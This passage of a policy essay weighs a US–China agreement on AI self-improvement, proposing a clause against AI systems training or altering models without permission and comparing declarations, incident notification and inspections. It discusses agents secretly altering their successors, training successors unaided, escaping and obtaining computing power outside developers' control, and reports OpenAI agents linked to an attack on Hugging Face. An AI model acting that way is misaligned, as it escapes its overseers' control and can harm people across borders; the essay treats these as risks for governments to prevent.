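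In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI policy researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse not to regulate the speed of development, since Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, even though the Epoch Capabilities Index shows Chinese models well behind. She lists recursive self-improvement as one way to widen the gap, so an American government that took this route would be pursuing recursive self-improvement in order to feel safe enough to restrict it.

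Caps on computing power or speed would favour either the United States or China, depending on the baseline. A ban on the self-improvement loop would constrain whichever country could run the loop first, which for now is probably the United States. China might therefore like that ban more than the United States would, if it believed that Americans would obey it, but without inspections it has little reason to believe that.

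Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for China. She suggested easier subjects, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI from terrorists.

### Which cases could they ban together?

| Case | Interests of the two governments | Prospects for a joint ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Both want their companies to do this | None |
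| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Both want the gains, and American companies already do it | None |
| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Each would like the other to be unable to run it | In words, perhaps; in practice only with inspections |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Neither wants it, but each would hide that it had happened | Good for a duty to prevent it, poor for a duty to report it |
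| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Neither wants it, and the damage could cross borders | Best of the five |

Cases 4 and 5 threaten both governments, regardless of which is ahead. A clause covering these cases could read: "Each party shall prevent AI systems under its jurisdiction from training or altering AI models without the permission of the people responsible for those systems." No government has proposed this wording.

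This clause bans unauthorised work, but it doesn't limit states because each can authorise its own projects. That weakness makes the clause acceptable to both governments. Neither would have to give up a programme or show the other how its researchers make decisions. Trump could sign it without costing any company money, and Xi could present it as keeping AI under human control.

A ban may be useful even if both governments already want to stop rogue agents, because a government acting alone will probably do too little. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. But suppose strict controls on agents cost a country 4 and prevent expected damage of 3 at home and 3 abroad. The country would not adopt them on its own. If both countries adopted them, each would pay 4 and avoid damage of 6, half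 from its own agents and half from the other's. A government that secretly broke the promise would save 4 but suffer 3 more damage at home, so it would gain only 1 by cheating.

The words "without the permission of the people responsible" also keep the clause from covering espionage. Intelligence agencies may want to use agents to break into foreign computers, and neither government would sign a text that stopped them. But a state could then release an agent as a weapon and claim that it had escaped. Requiring each party to help shut down its own runaway agents would make that excuse harder to maintain, because the state would have to help destroy its weapon or be seen refusing.

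"Under its jurisdiction" would also need a clearer definition. Anyone can download some Chinese models, so an escaped agent might use Chinese weights on a server in Virginia. The host country can disconnect the server, but the Chinese developer may know better how the model behaves. The country where the computers are located would probably have to be responsible for the agent, and the developer's country would have a separate duty to answer technical questions.

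### Declarations, warnings and inspections

The two governments could adopt the clause in three forms, which ask very different things of them.

| Form | Precedent | What each state must do | Cases it could affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The 2024 nuclear sentence | State a shared principle | All five, loosely | Each state judges its own compliance |
| Duty to notify | A 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents | Warn the other side of certain incidents | Case 5, and case 4 if the harm spreads | A state may hide an embarrassing incident |
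| Verified treaty | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare sites and admit inspectors | Case 3 as well, if the text names decisions that people must make | Most of the tools aren't ready, and inspectors would see secrets |

The 1971 agreement is the closest model for rogue agents. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Neither side had to let the other inspect its weapons or accept a limit on how many it had. They could agree because a rogue launch would have been a disaster for the country that lost control as well as for its target.

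The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could grow into something similar. So far, Bessent has described it as a way for either side to give warning, not a duty to do so. A duty would need a list of reportable incidents. If every unrequested change by an agent counted, the two governments would exchange thousands of notices a year, so the list might start with agents that obtain computing power outside their developer's control. The reporting deadline should run from discovery, because OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory would have to tell its own government first, and both countries would need a law requiring it to do so.

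Bill, who wrote his proposal with the help of GPT-6 Astra and doubts that the politics allow it, lists incident notification alongside nuclear command and biological risks. He wants quarterly meetings in a neutral country and says that China's security ministries and army must attend, because civilian regulators could not deal with some of the most serious risks. Including them seems right for case 5, because an official who learned that a swarm of agents was spreading through American networks would need someone in Beijing who could order the servers on the Chinese side shut down.

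If Beijing reported an escaped agent and Washington publicly treated the report as an admission of an attack, Chinese officials would have good reason not to report the next one. Bessent has said that any AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. The two governments could promise not to use a prompt warning as evidence against the state that gave it, at least while that state was helping to stop the agent.

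A duty to notify would not restrain a government that ran case 3, because it would see no incident to report. Its officials could honestly tell their counterparts that every system was doing what its owners had authorised.
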